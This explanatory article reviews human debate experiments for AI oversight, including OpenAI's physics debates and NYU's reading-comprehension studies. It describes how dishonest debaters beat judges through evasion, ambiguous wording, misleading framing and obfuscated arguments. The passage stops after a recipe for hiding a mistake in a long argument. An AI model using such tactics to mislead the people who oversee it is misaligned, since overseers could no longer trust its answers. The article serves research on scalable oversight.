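# Human debate experiments with judges who lack the evidence: OpenAI's physics debates and the QuALITY reading-comprehension studies

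## The problem of judging an expert who knows more than you

Debate is meant to get correct answers out of an expert whose work the questioner cannot check. Two informed parties argue for different answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Between 2019 and 2023, groups at OpenAI and New York University (NYU) tested it with human debaters, with conflicting results. At OpenAI, debaters defending wrong answers about physics kept finding new ways to win. Two NYU studies in 2022 found that reading the debaters' arguments did not clearly help judges. A third, in 2023, found that judges did better after a debate than after questioning a single adviser.

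### Paying for answers that look right

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in the second half of 2019, starts with the example of someone who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This works when the layperson can tell a good answer from a bad one. Otherwise, it rewards lazy and incorrect work, because the physicist earns nothing extra for the effort of being right and may well earn more for a wrong answer that agrees with the layperson's intuition than for a right one that sounds odd.

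AI companies train their systems using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce whatever the second one scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an NYU study, that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, they will train the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

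Barnes and colleagues cite an early example from OpenAI. An agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because its human evaluator saw only a two-dimensional clip, in which the wrong behaviour looked right. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute to the training. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are other tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For harder tasks, a person would not notice the flaws in an answer without help. A system could learn to point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the criticism of that criticism.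 Continuing this chain of criticism leads to debate.

In a debate, two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent gains by letting a false claim pass. The method depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Once training has found that strategy, the system can answer questions without a debate.

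Irving and Askell's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches, or about Alaska in summer. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but the judge can treat that path as evidence about the whole tree, because each debater had an incentive to pick the strongest reply at each step. Irving and Askell note that the quality of the answers drops if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win.

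Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to analyze what debate could settle in principle. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the question, even if doing so takes an astronomically long time. With two perfect debaters, a judge who can carry out only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, far more than the same judge could settle alone.

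For example, Alice might claim to know how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks out the false part, and they continue until one number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that last number is prime. Irving and colleagues call such results only analogies, and the method requires Bob to always know which half is false. The scale has still been useful to Barnes and colleagues, who used it to rate a later change to the rules.

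### A judge who sees six pixels

Debate is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their judges, but in 2018 few systems were better than people at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that a difference in knowledge stood in for a difference in reasoning ability.

Their first test used programs instead of people. The debate was over which digit appeared in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to guess a digit from a few of its bright pixels, picked at random. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. The two debaters were search programs that saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and then they took turns uncovering pixels for the judge. Neither could fake a pixel, but the one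 defending the false digit could choose misleading ones. At the end, the judge picked whichever of the two named digits better fitted the visible pixels.

The honest player won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. The scoring favored the liar, because the programs tried all nine possible lies for every image and gave the liar the point if any one of them succeeded.

Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance, which gave the honest player a fixed claim to attack. Without that rule, the liar won on any wrong guess by the judge, and the honest player's share of wins fell to 59.7% and 74.4%. The lies that still worked under the rule clustered on 8s and 9s, and another rule probably explains many of them. The debaters could uncover only bright pixels, the ones that make up the digit's strokes, so an honest player facing a false "8" could not point to the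 empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version of the game with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The two debaters see the photograph, but the judge doesn't. The debaters argue in ordinary language, draw rectangles on a background that looks blank to the judge, and may each reveal one pixel per game. Suppose Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass behind a dog. Alice replies that there would then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to tell another lie. Eventually they disagree about one pixel that Bob can't explain with another lie, and Alice reveals it.

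In informal play the honest side usually won, but nobody ran a formal experiment. Irving and Askell were wary of the result because a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People have trouble lying that quickly, so this would expose a human liar, but we might learn nothing from it about an AI liar.

### People in place of machines

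In 2019 no AI system could hold a real debate in natural language, but Irving and Askell argued that researchers shouldn't wait for one. Much of the uncertainty about debate concerns the judge, and researchers can study human judges through social science experiments in which two people who know a subject play the parts of the AI systems.

They thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge above some threshold of ability would leave a debate less biased and better informed, while debaters would learn to exploit the biases of a judge below it. They said the threshold was only an intuition and that they did not know whether people are above it.

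In the original proposal, both agents choose their answers freely and may even agree. Human debaters might both tell the truth out of habit, so the experimenters assign one the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other a wrong one (the dishonest debater). Experts may also be poor liars, since most have practice only in trying to be right. If they lie clumsily, honesty would win in the experiment even though more practised liars might have beaten it. People also reveal that they are lying through their tone of voice or the extra time they take to invent something plausible.

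The experimenters must also choose a question they know the right answer to, with a plausible wrong answer and a full proof too long to fit in the debate. The judge needs something to check, because otherwise, as in a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw, the judge can't tell who is right.

Irving and Askell informally tried a few expert debates on questions in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

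In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) named a closely related design *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a procedure that lets the weaker group match the stronger group's judgments. For instance, people who cannot program might try to supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would then assess how well they did. No group of people could do this check for a system that surpasses everyone at the task.

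In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified form of this, using existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The experiment did not include debate, but Michael and colleagues describe their study as a variant of the same design, with human debaters as the experts.

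### Three kinds of expertise gap

The studies differ in what the judge lacks. In the OpenAI physics debates, the judge lacked knowledge and could not work out the answer even after reading the whole question. Bowman and colleagues also relied on missing knowledge for half of their experiment, which used questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. A quotation rarely settles such a dispute, because the judge has to follow an argument built from unfamiliar concepts. Barnes and colleagues, who ran the OpenAI debates, also tried hiding a text from the judge, but they preferred physics partly because they thought debate would eventually have to cope with unfamiliar concepts.

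Other studies limited judges' reading time. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds in total for the passage and the arguments. The same group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed five minutes for each judgment. Bowman and colleagues also set a five-minute limit in the other half of their experiment, but it did not stop one of their five participants from scoring 89% without any help, against 49% for the others. They left that person out of the results, along with a similar outlier on the exam questions.

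Michael and colleagues hid the text from their judges, who saw only what the debaters wrote and the short excerpts they chose to quote. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did the same with AI debaters. Because the stories are fiction, outside knowledge is almost no use, and in 91% of the NYU debates the judge started within five percentage points of 50%. Hiding the text creates a clean gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, but every quotation narrows it, and debaters with unlimited space could reveal the entire story. The gap is also only in access to information, which Khan and colleagues acknowledge is just one way in which future models may be stronger than their supervisors.

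### What to compare a debate with

A judge who guesses between two answers is right half of the time, so a score after a debate means little without a baseline. The lowest baseline is the score of a judge who sees only the question and the two answers, whom Khan and colleagues call a *naive judge*. Their human judges scored 60% this way, so the wording of the questions must contain some clues. In studies that limited the judge's time, the nearest equivalent is the score of a judge who reads the passage under a time limit, without a debate.

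Comparing debate with evidence alone is a tougher test. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues showed some judges only the passage, others the passage with excerpts the debaters had picked, and others the passage, the excerpts and the written arguments. The difference between the last two groups measures what the arguments add. This test is tougher because somebody who knows the story has chosen the excerpts, and so has already done much of the searching the judge would otherwise have to do.

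Michael and colleagues introduced *consultancy*, in which the judge questions one expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge sees as much text per round in either format. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a single adviser advises a person who cannot check the advice, and deliberately tries to mislead them in half of the sessions. They acknowledge that a real model may be right much more often than that, so showing that debate beats consultancy does not show that it beats an ordinary AI assistant. OpenAI's early plans in 2019 included a similar test, in which judges would read a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one.

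An *expert judge*, who answers with the whole text in view, sets the upper limit on accuracy. Khan and colleagues did not test human expert judges. They used the 89% accuracy reported in the QuALITY paper for readers who had the passages, and treated it as a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader got right. The physics debates have no direct counterpart, since their judges could already see the whole question.

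## OpenAI's physics debates and the rules they led to

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving had people debate physics problems in front of judges who didn't understand the physics. When they saw how wrong answers could win, they rewrote the rules to favour honesty. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. She described it as fiddling around, with people pretending to be the AI models and playing to win while the team adjusted the rules.

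Barnes and colleagues set a target for judge accuracy, but neither their write-up nor a December 2020 follow-up includes a table of judge accuracy or a count of the debates. The work is good evidence that certain dishonest tactics exist and that people find them quickly, but much weaker evidence that the rules written to stop those tactics work.

### From crowdworkers to internal trials

The team first planned something closer to a normal experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then read the transcripts and pick an answer. The team would compare their accuracy with how well they did before seeing any information and after reading a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one.

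The OpenAI team worried that Mechanical Turk workers, who try to finish as fast as they can, wouldn't produce good data even if screened for intelligence. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters. So they brought in better judges and let them question the debaters directly. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a single debate, so there was little point in collecting statistics from crowdworkers on the same format.

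The new target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues also wanted participants and experimenters to come away feeling that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, honesty should win by a lot, because the honest debater can always attack the flaw in the other side's argument. A small gain over a baseline wouldn't show such a large advantage. The high target was also quicker to test, because a few wins for wrong answers are enough to suggest that a format is far below 90%, while detecting a small improvement takes many judgments.

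The team then repeatedly ran debates and revised the rules. When a format failed, they tried to state the problem precisely and design a rule against it that was simple enough for people to follow. If a format worked reliably, they planned to test it with harder questions, more debates, outside critics and perhaps a bounty. If they had found one question on which one dishonest strategy reliably won, they would have counted that as a useful negative result. They would have counted a format that passed every test as a positive result, though they admitted that it might still fail against debaters better than any human.

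This was a fast way to find flaws, but it gave up the controlled comparison. Most of the testing was internal, so the people who designed the rules also had a large part in deciding whether they worked. In one debate, about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides.

### Choosing the questions

Once the team had set aside hidden texts in favour of physics, they took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems in areas from mechanics to relativity that need careful thought and little calculation. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube melts, if the cube has a large air bubble inside. (The level stays the same. The floating cube displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

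The experimenters needed questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They also had to understand each question well enough to tell which claims in a debate were false. They avoided questions that a single insight could settle, because they wanted to study arguments that combine several lines of reasoning. They left out formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work there.

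Some promising questions turned out to be unusable. One was about the odd behaviour of a slinky. Videos clearly show what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why, so the honest side would have had only the video to argue from. In other cases, someone writing the dishonest argument realised that it was pretty reasonable, because the question left out something that mattered.

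Barnes and colleagues say they were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". That makes sense for finding problems, but it means they picked questions on which debate was likely to fail. Even if they had published a failure rate, we couldn't use it to judge how well debate works on questions in general.

### How wrong answers won

The most basic problem with free-text debates was evasion. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided the question by asking what "varying" meant, suggesting one possible reading, and then asking why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. A judge could easily mistake this for a reasonable request for clarification.

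After a few such exchanges, the judge lost track of which questions each side had answered. The debaters often repeated the most compelling part of their own case in slightly different words, when they were supposed to be narrowing down where they disagreed.

Barnes told Filan that she thought better reading comprehension would not have solved the problem. Suppose a judge who reads perfectly follows a debate between two physicists about something the judge doesn't understand, and each physicist says there is a flaw in the other's argument. The judge can't tell which alleged flaw deserves a closer look, but the debaters know, so the rules should let them direct the judge's attention without letting the dishonest debater direct it somewhere useless.

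Dishonest debaters also won by controlling how the judge thought about the question. They broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made a series of true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework. If they did this well, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking the dishonest debater's argument. Barnes and colleagues thought honest debaters did worse in that position than when they were building their own case.

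The team also worried that whoever spoke first or last might have an advantage. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that attack and defence are known to be unequal in competitive policy debate. The team doesn't report testing either concern, but both were easy to design around. They decided that the two debaters should move at the same time, and that each should build an argument and get to attack the other's.

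### Recursion on a single objection

To stop evasion, the team made each round of debate narrow to one disputed claim from the round before. They called this *recursion*. Each round concerns a claim and an objection to it, with one debater defending each, and runs as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made of two to four supporting claims. The argument and the statement it supports must fit into 250 characters.
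2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters in total. They may object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate, so nobody returns to the other objections.
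5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches a preset depth, the judge decides the final round.

A debater who challenges an objection in step 3 therefore stakes the entire debate on it. Barnes and colleagues hadn't worked out who should choose the objection in step 4, so they let the dishonest debater choose it because they considered this the conservative assumption.

The judge reads the earlier rounds only for context. The team tells the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims, and asks whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The judge should rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that the debater has lied, and can accept anything both debaters agree on. These rules make the judge's task much easier than weighing two complete arguments about physics.

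When two AI systems debate, neither is guaranteed to be honest. Barnes and colleagues argue that assuming one honest debater doesn't harm the incentives. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half of the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge chooses between two liars. They thought training might be difficult, because a system learns by small improvements and might not be rewarded for lying a little less. A reader of the write-up on an online forum suggested that such a system might be rewarded after all, because if a debate ends when somebody is caught in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. But the reader conceded that this depends on how strict judges are about errors on side issues, since a liar who is about to be caught will argue that the point is irrelevant.

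Barnes told Filan that when the last round decides everything, a transcript doesn't have to convince anyone who reads it. Most of its claims go unexamined, and the reader has to assume that the other debater would have attacked any that were false. The result then depends heavily on the judge being right about the small claim at the end. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a theoretical post from 2025, explains that low average error might not be enough here because debaters could steer towards strange questions on which people are unusually likely to be wrong.

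The team was also unsure what judges should conclude from a concession. Under the rules, if a debate ended early, judges were supposed to assume that each conceded objection would probably have held up. Barnes and colleagues were pretty sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has good reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge it only if doing so gives them a better chance of winning than conceding. Both choices depend on how the judge will interpret them, and the judge's interpretation depends on how debaters make those choices.

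### Ambiguity, from primes to icebergs

Recursion made it harder to dodge a question, but it exposed another way to cheat. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
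| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

The trick relies on the ambiguity of the word "between". The dishonest debater gets five primes up to 10 by adding the three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) to two more "between 5 and 10". There are two only if "between" includes 5, but then 5 has been counted twice and the two counts can't simply be added. If "between" excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the claim of two primes is false because only 7 is left. A dishonest debater who can wait to see which step the honest debater disputes will include 5 when defending the count and exclude it when defending the addition.

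In general, the dishonest debater claims X and argues that X implies the wrong answer. X has one meaning that is true but doesn't imply that answer, and another that implies it but is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and then retreats to a modest one when challenged.

An honest debater can deal with a single vague word by asking what it means, but ambiguity in the physics debates was much harder to handle. In one of the iceberg debates, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, it does displace more water than that ice did before, but the trapped air had been displacing water too, and the total doesn't change. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together,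 an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could defend the first half of the argument with one meaning and the second half with the other.

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" was ambiguous in other ways too. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because the iceberg is a little buoyant in air. The displacement might also include displaced air. Any of these distinctions could decide whether a statement in the debate was correct.

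The honest debater could try telling the judge that the other side had used the phrase in one sense at the top of the debate and was now defending it in another. This only sometimes worked, and it used up a lot of the 250 characters. Recursion made the problem worse by separating a claim from its context. Barnes explained to Filan that someone who sees a phrase in one context can easily settle on one reading and never notice that it conflicts with a context they haven't seen. The judge can't simply penalise vagueness, because with so little space honest debaters are inevitably vague too.

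### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of making both debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, so that they couldn't change their story. She soon decided this was hopeless, because the debate could go in too many directions and an opponent would look for the ones nobody had prepared for. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate.

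This became *cross-examination*. If the debaters are AI systems, the experimenters can save a copy of one at the moment it makes a statement. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask that copy what it meant. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. The copy hasn't seen the later rounds, so it can't tailor its answer to them. The judge sees only the exchange that the opponent decides to quote, so the opponent may ask the same question, say, ten times and quote whichever answer is most useful.

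In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" with inequality signs before deciding what to object to. The dishonest debater says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Under that definition the addition is correct but the count is false, so the honest debater objects to the count. The judge then only has to notice that 7 is the only prime in that range.

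For the iceberg, the question is whether the displacement includes the air or just the ice. If the copy says just the ice, the honest debater can accept that the displacement increases but dispute that this makes water spill. If the copy says the ice and the air, the honest debater can reply that the air doesn't sink lower in the water, because it escapes. If the copy is asked repeatedly and gives both answers, it contradicts itself.

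The copy could also refuse to answer, or insist that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and show the judge that the other side was being evasive. They added that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. I think this is the weakest part of the design, since evasion was the original problem and an honest debater also has to reject some badly worded questions. The team acknowledged that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They reported that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but didn't say how many or how often it failed.

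### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also had a theoretical argument for the new rule, based on the complexity classes that Irving and colleagues had used to analyze the original game. Without debate, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once somebody supplies them. Debate extends this to PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination extends it to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long, too long for the judge to read.

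Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because its transcript has to be short enough for the judge to read. A computer could work out who wins by searching through all possible moves one at a time, using only about as much memory as the transcript takes up.

A debate about a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps shows where this limit comes from. The dishonest debater lies about the final state, and also says what the computer's memory contained at the start and at the halfway point. If the debaters can describe each state exactly, they can keep halving the disputed part of the computation, as in the original game's count of primes. After about n rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

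If each state is too big to fit in the transcript, the dishonest debater can describe it only vaguely. In the first round, the honest debater can still tell which half contains the error. The state that really follows from the start must differ in at least one bit from the state that would lead to the false ending, so the honest debater asks about that bit and challenges the half that the answer makes false. But in later rounds, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. An enormous number of possible midpoints fit some reading of the beginning, and an enormous number fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both, so no reasonable number of questions will reveal which half contains the error.

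Cross-examination solves this by sending every question to a copy of the opponent from the start of the game. That copy doesn't know which half the debaters chose, so its answers can't depend on that choice. If it gives one answer more than half of the time for every bit of every state, the honest debater can act as if the opponent had written out the entire computation in advance, and can keep choosing the half with the error until one step is left.

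A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater states them as the early copy would, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes one, the honest debater asks the early copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

The argument requires the honest debater to know what the other side's copy would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the two debaters copies of the same model. A forum reader objected that copies needn't know everything about each other, because two identical people racing to solve separate puzzles wouldn't spend time on each other's. Someone replied that the debaters would share activations, meaning the model's internal working as it runs, as well as the same trained weights. Barnes described the design to Filan in the same way. The person who replied was also less unsure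 about such details than about whether anything in this direction would work at all. Another reader found the document with the NEXP proof hard to parse and asked for a version in standard terms.

The team also raised a problem with cross-examination: it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own saved copies, when all of them are the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies at which neither side would gain by changing its own. Training on such a game might never settle on a stable strategy.

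The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had come to see this assumption as the main obstacle to debate.

### Doing it with people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team needed a substitute for human debaters.

One option was *backtracking*. If a debater's answer to a cross-examination question surprises the opponent, both return to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there, where the opponent can make different moves. If they reach the end without backtracking, each must have been able to predict all the answers that mattered, which is as good as having had them in writing from the start.

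The debate format requires some goodwill from the debaters. A debater who is about to lose could backtrack forever. The two sides also have to explain to each other what they mean to reduce surprises, so the dishonest debater has to be quite open with the opponent while deceiving the judge. Barnes and colleagues considered this acceptable because they were trying to imitate a rule that AI systems could be made to follow without any goodwill.

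The other option, which the researchers hadn't tested when they published the write-up, was a game between two teams of two. One member of each team, here called Alice and Bob, debates while their partners are out of the room. Alice and Bob also write notes about what they mean, which the judge never sees. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed the meaning of an earlier statement to suit the current argument, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes up to that statement and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which, and tries to identify the one from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate.

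Forum readers found a flaw in this almost immediately. A blind guess between two answers is right half the time, so even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team should challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of persuading the judge has dropped below 50%, whether or not it suspects anything. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, which could be useful in itself.

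One reader proposed limiting challenges to yes-or-no questions and having Alice win outright if Bob and his partner disagreed. Another pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to always say "yes". Someone replied that this wouldn't be safe, because Alice could word the question so that a "yes" helped her. But Alice could also ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently, and nobody in the discussion had a good solution to that problem.

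*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up from December 2020, describes a simpler version with no guessing. When someone asks Bob what he meant, his partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the original statement, and answers for him, so Bob has a reason to leave clear notes.

### The rules at the end of 2020

The team changed several other rules during 2020. They had considered choosing the objection for the next round at random from the two debaters' preferences. But the dishonest debater could then keep asking the same question whenever their preference was picked, so the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand.

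They fixed this by asking each debater, at the end of a round, whether they would give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because finding it will win back more than they lost, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. She was as worried about liars forcing draws as about liars winning, since a method that always ends in draws is useless.

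Barnes and Christiano also returned to the misleading framework, in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false. Recursion had not helped, because the honest debater had to choose a claim to dispute and none of them was wrong. They therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can now choose that question for the next round and explain what is misleading.

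By this stage, debaters argued about which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. This avoids some old puzzles about truth, such as whether "the King of France is bald" is false when France has no king, but it doesn't remove every difficulty of this kind. A forum reader had asked what debate should do with a question like "Are viruses alive?", which people have dealt with by giving up on the category. The reader thought questions of value would be worse, because someone who decides that "right" is too vague still has to choose between two actions.

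Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. A judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins and losses with a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating their real belief. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what actually happened, the honest debater averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18, because the dishonest debater's large losses when the claim is false outweigh the small gains when it is true.

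Judges recruited through Positly, a service that finds people for online studies, had judged poorly, at least partly because they weren't paying attention or couldn't reason critically. So the team started to accept only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one problem wrong on an easy physics quiz. This selects for careful people who don't know much physics, as the experiment required, but we couldn't infer from their results how an average person would do.

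The other addition was a *question-definer*, who rules on what a physics problem is asking when the debaters can't tell. This person knows about as much physics as the judge and can read other problems from the same set to learn their usual simplifications, but doesn't see the debate or the answer. Without this role, debaters could spend their time arguing over definitions, and researchers would learn more about the book than about debate.

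### Looking for better liars

A small group had developed all these rules by trying to beat its own system. In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to try, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. She wanted people who were good at physics, very good at argument and deception, and convinced that some dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom the team was recruiting at $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

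Most of the questions were harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, and a few were puzzles about probability and statistics. The judges again came from Mechanical Turk, this time after a selection process, and had five minutes to judge the final round. If the rules held up against a few opponents, Barnes planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. She predicted that the person with the better answer should win if they understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a bit.

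A test like this also bears on the most general worry forum readers raised about the original write-up. One feared that training on debates would produce systems that are good at convincing people, and that nobody would notice the problem until the systems faced questions whose answers people couldn't check another way. Another reader shared the worry but thought it was a question about human psychology that only more debates with real people could answer.

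Barnes and Christiano gave no tally of wins and losses when they reported back that December, but they described a tactic that none of the new rules could stop. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find.

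## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Recursion and cross-examination work only if the honest debater knows where the other side's mistake is or can find it by asking questions. Barnes and Christiano called an argument that prevents this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so the argument must contain an error, but it has a great many steps and very few errors. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being false.

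Irving and others had suggested in theory, several years earlier, that an argument could have a flaw neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano were the first to observe that people arguing in ordinary language could often produce such arguments.

### The two pipes

The first sign of this problem came in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of the debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. A correct argument that one pipe squirts farther would therefore have to mention friction or some other loss of energy.

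Barnes's dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, which is that a fluid at constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. Applying the principle to the pipes suggested that one of them had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. But the principle holds only if no energy is lost, so Barnes was pretty sure the argument was wrong. When she switched to the honest side, she couldn't say which step contained the mistake.

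She could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, a simpler and perhaps more convincing argument. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this because they wanted one small claim to decide the debate. Under their rules, if a debater couldn't show a flaw in an argument, the judge assumed it was correct.

They named this the *long computation problem* and described a version that involves counting. In the original debate about prime numbers, the honest debater always knew which half of a false count to challenge. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals and have to estimate over longer ones. Both happen to know the true total for one very long interval, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. The dishonest debater then estimates the count for each half and splits the excess between them, making each about 4 too high. The honest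 debater can't estimate precisely enough to tell which half is wrong, and has to guess.

Each further split halves the excess. If the original interval is 1,024 times longer than the debaters can count, they reach one they can count after ten splits. By then the claimed count is too high by less than 0.01 on average. Counts are whole numbers, so the final claim is nearly always exactly right, and the dishonest debater wins.

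### A recipe for hiding a mistake

By the end of 2020 the team could produce such arguments on purpose, and Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for doing so. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false would help support the wrong answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those two statements by the same method.

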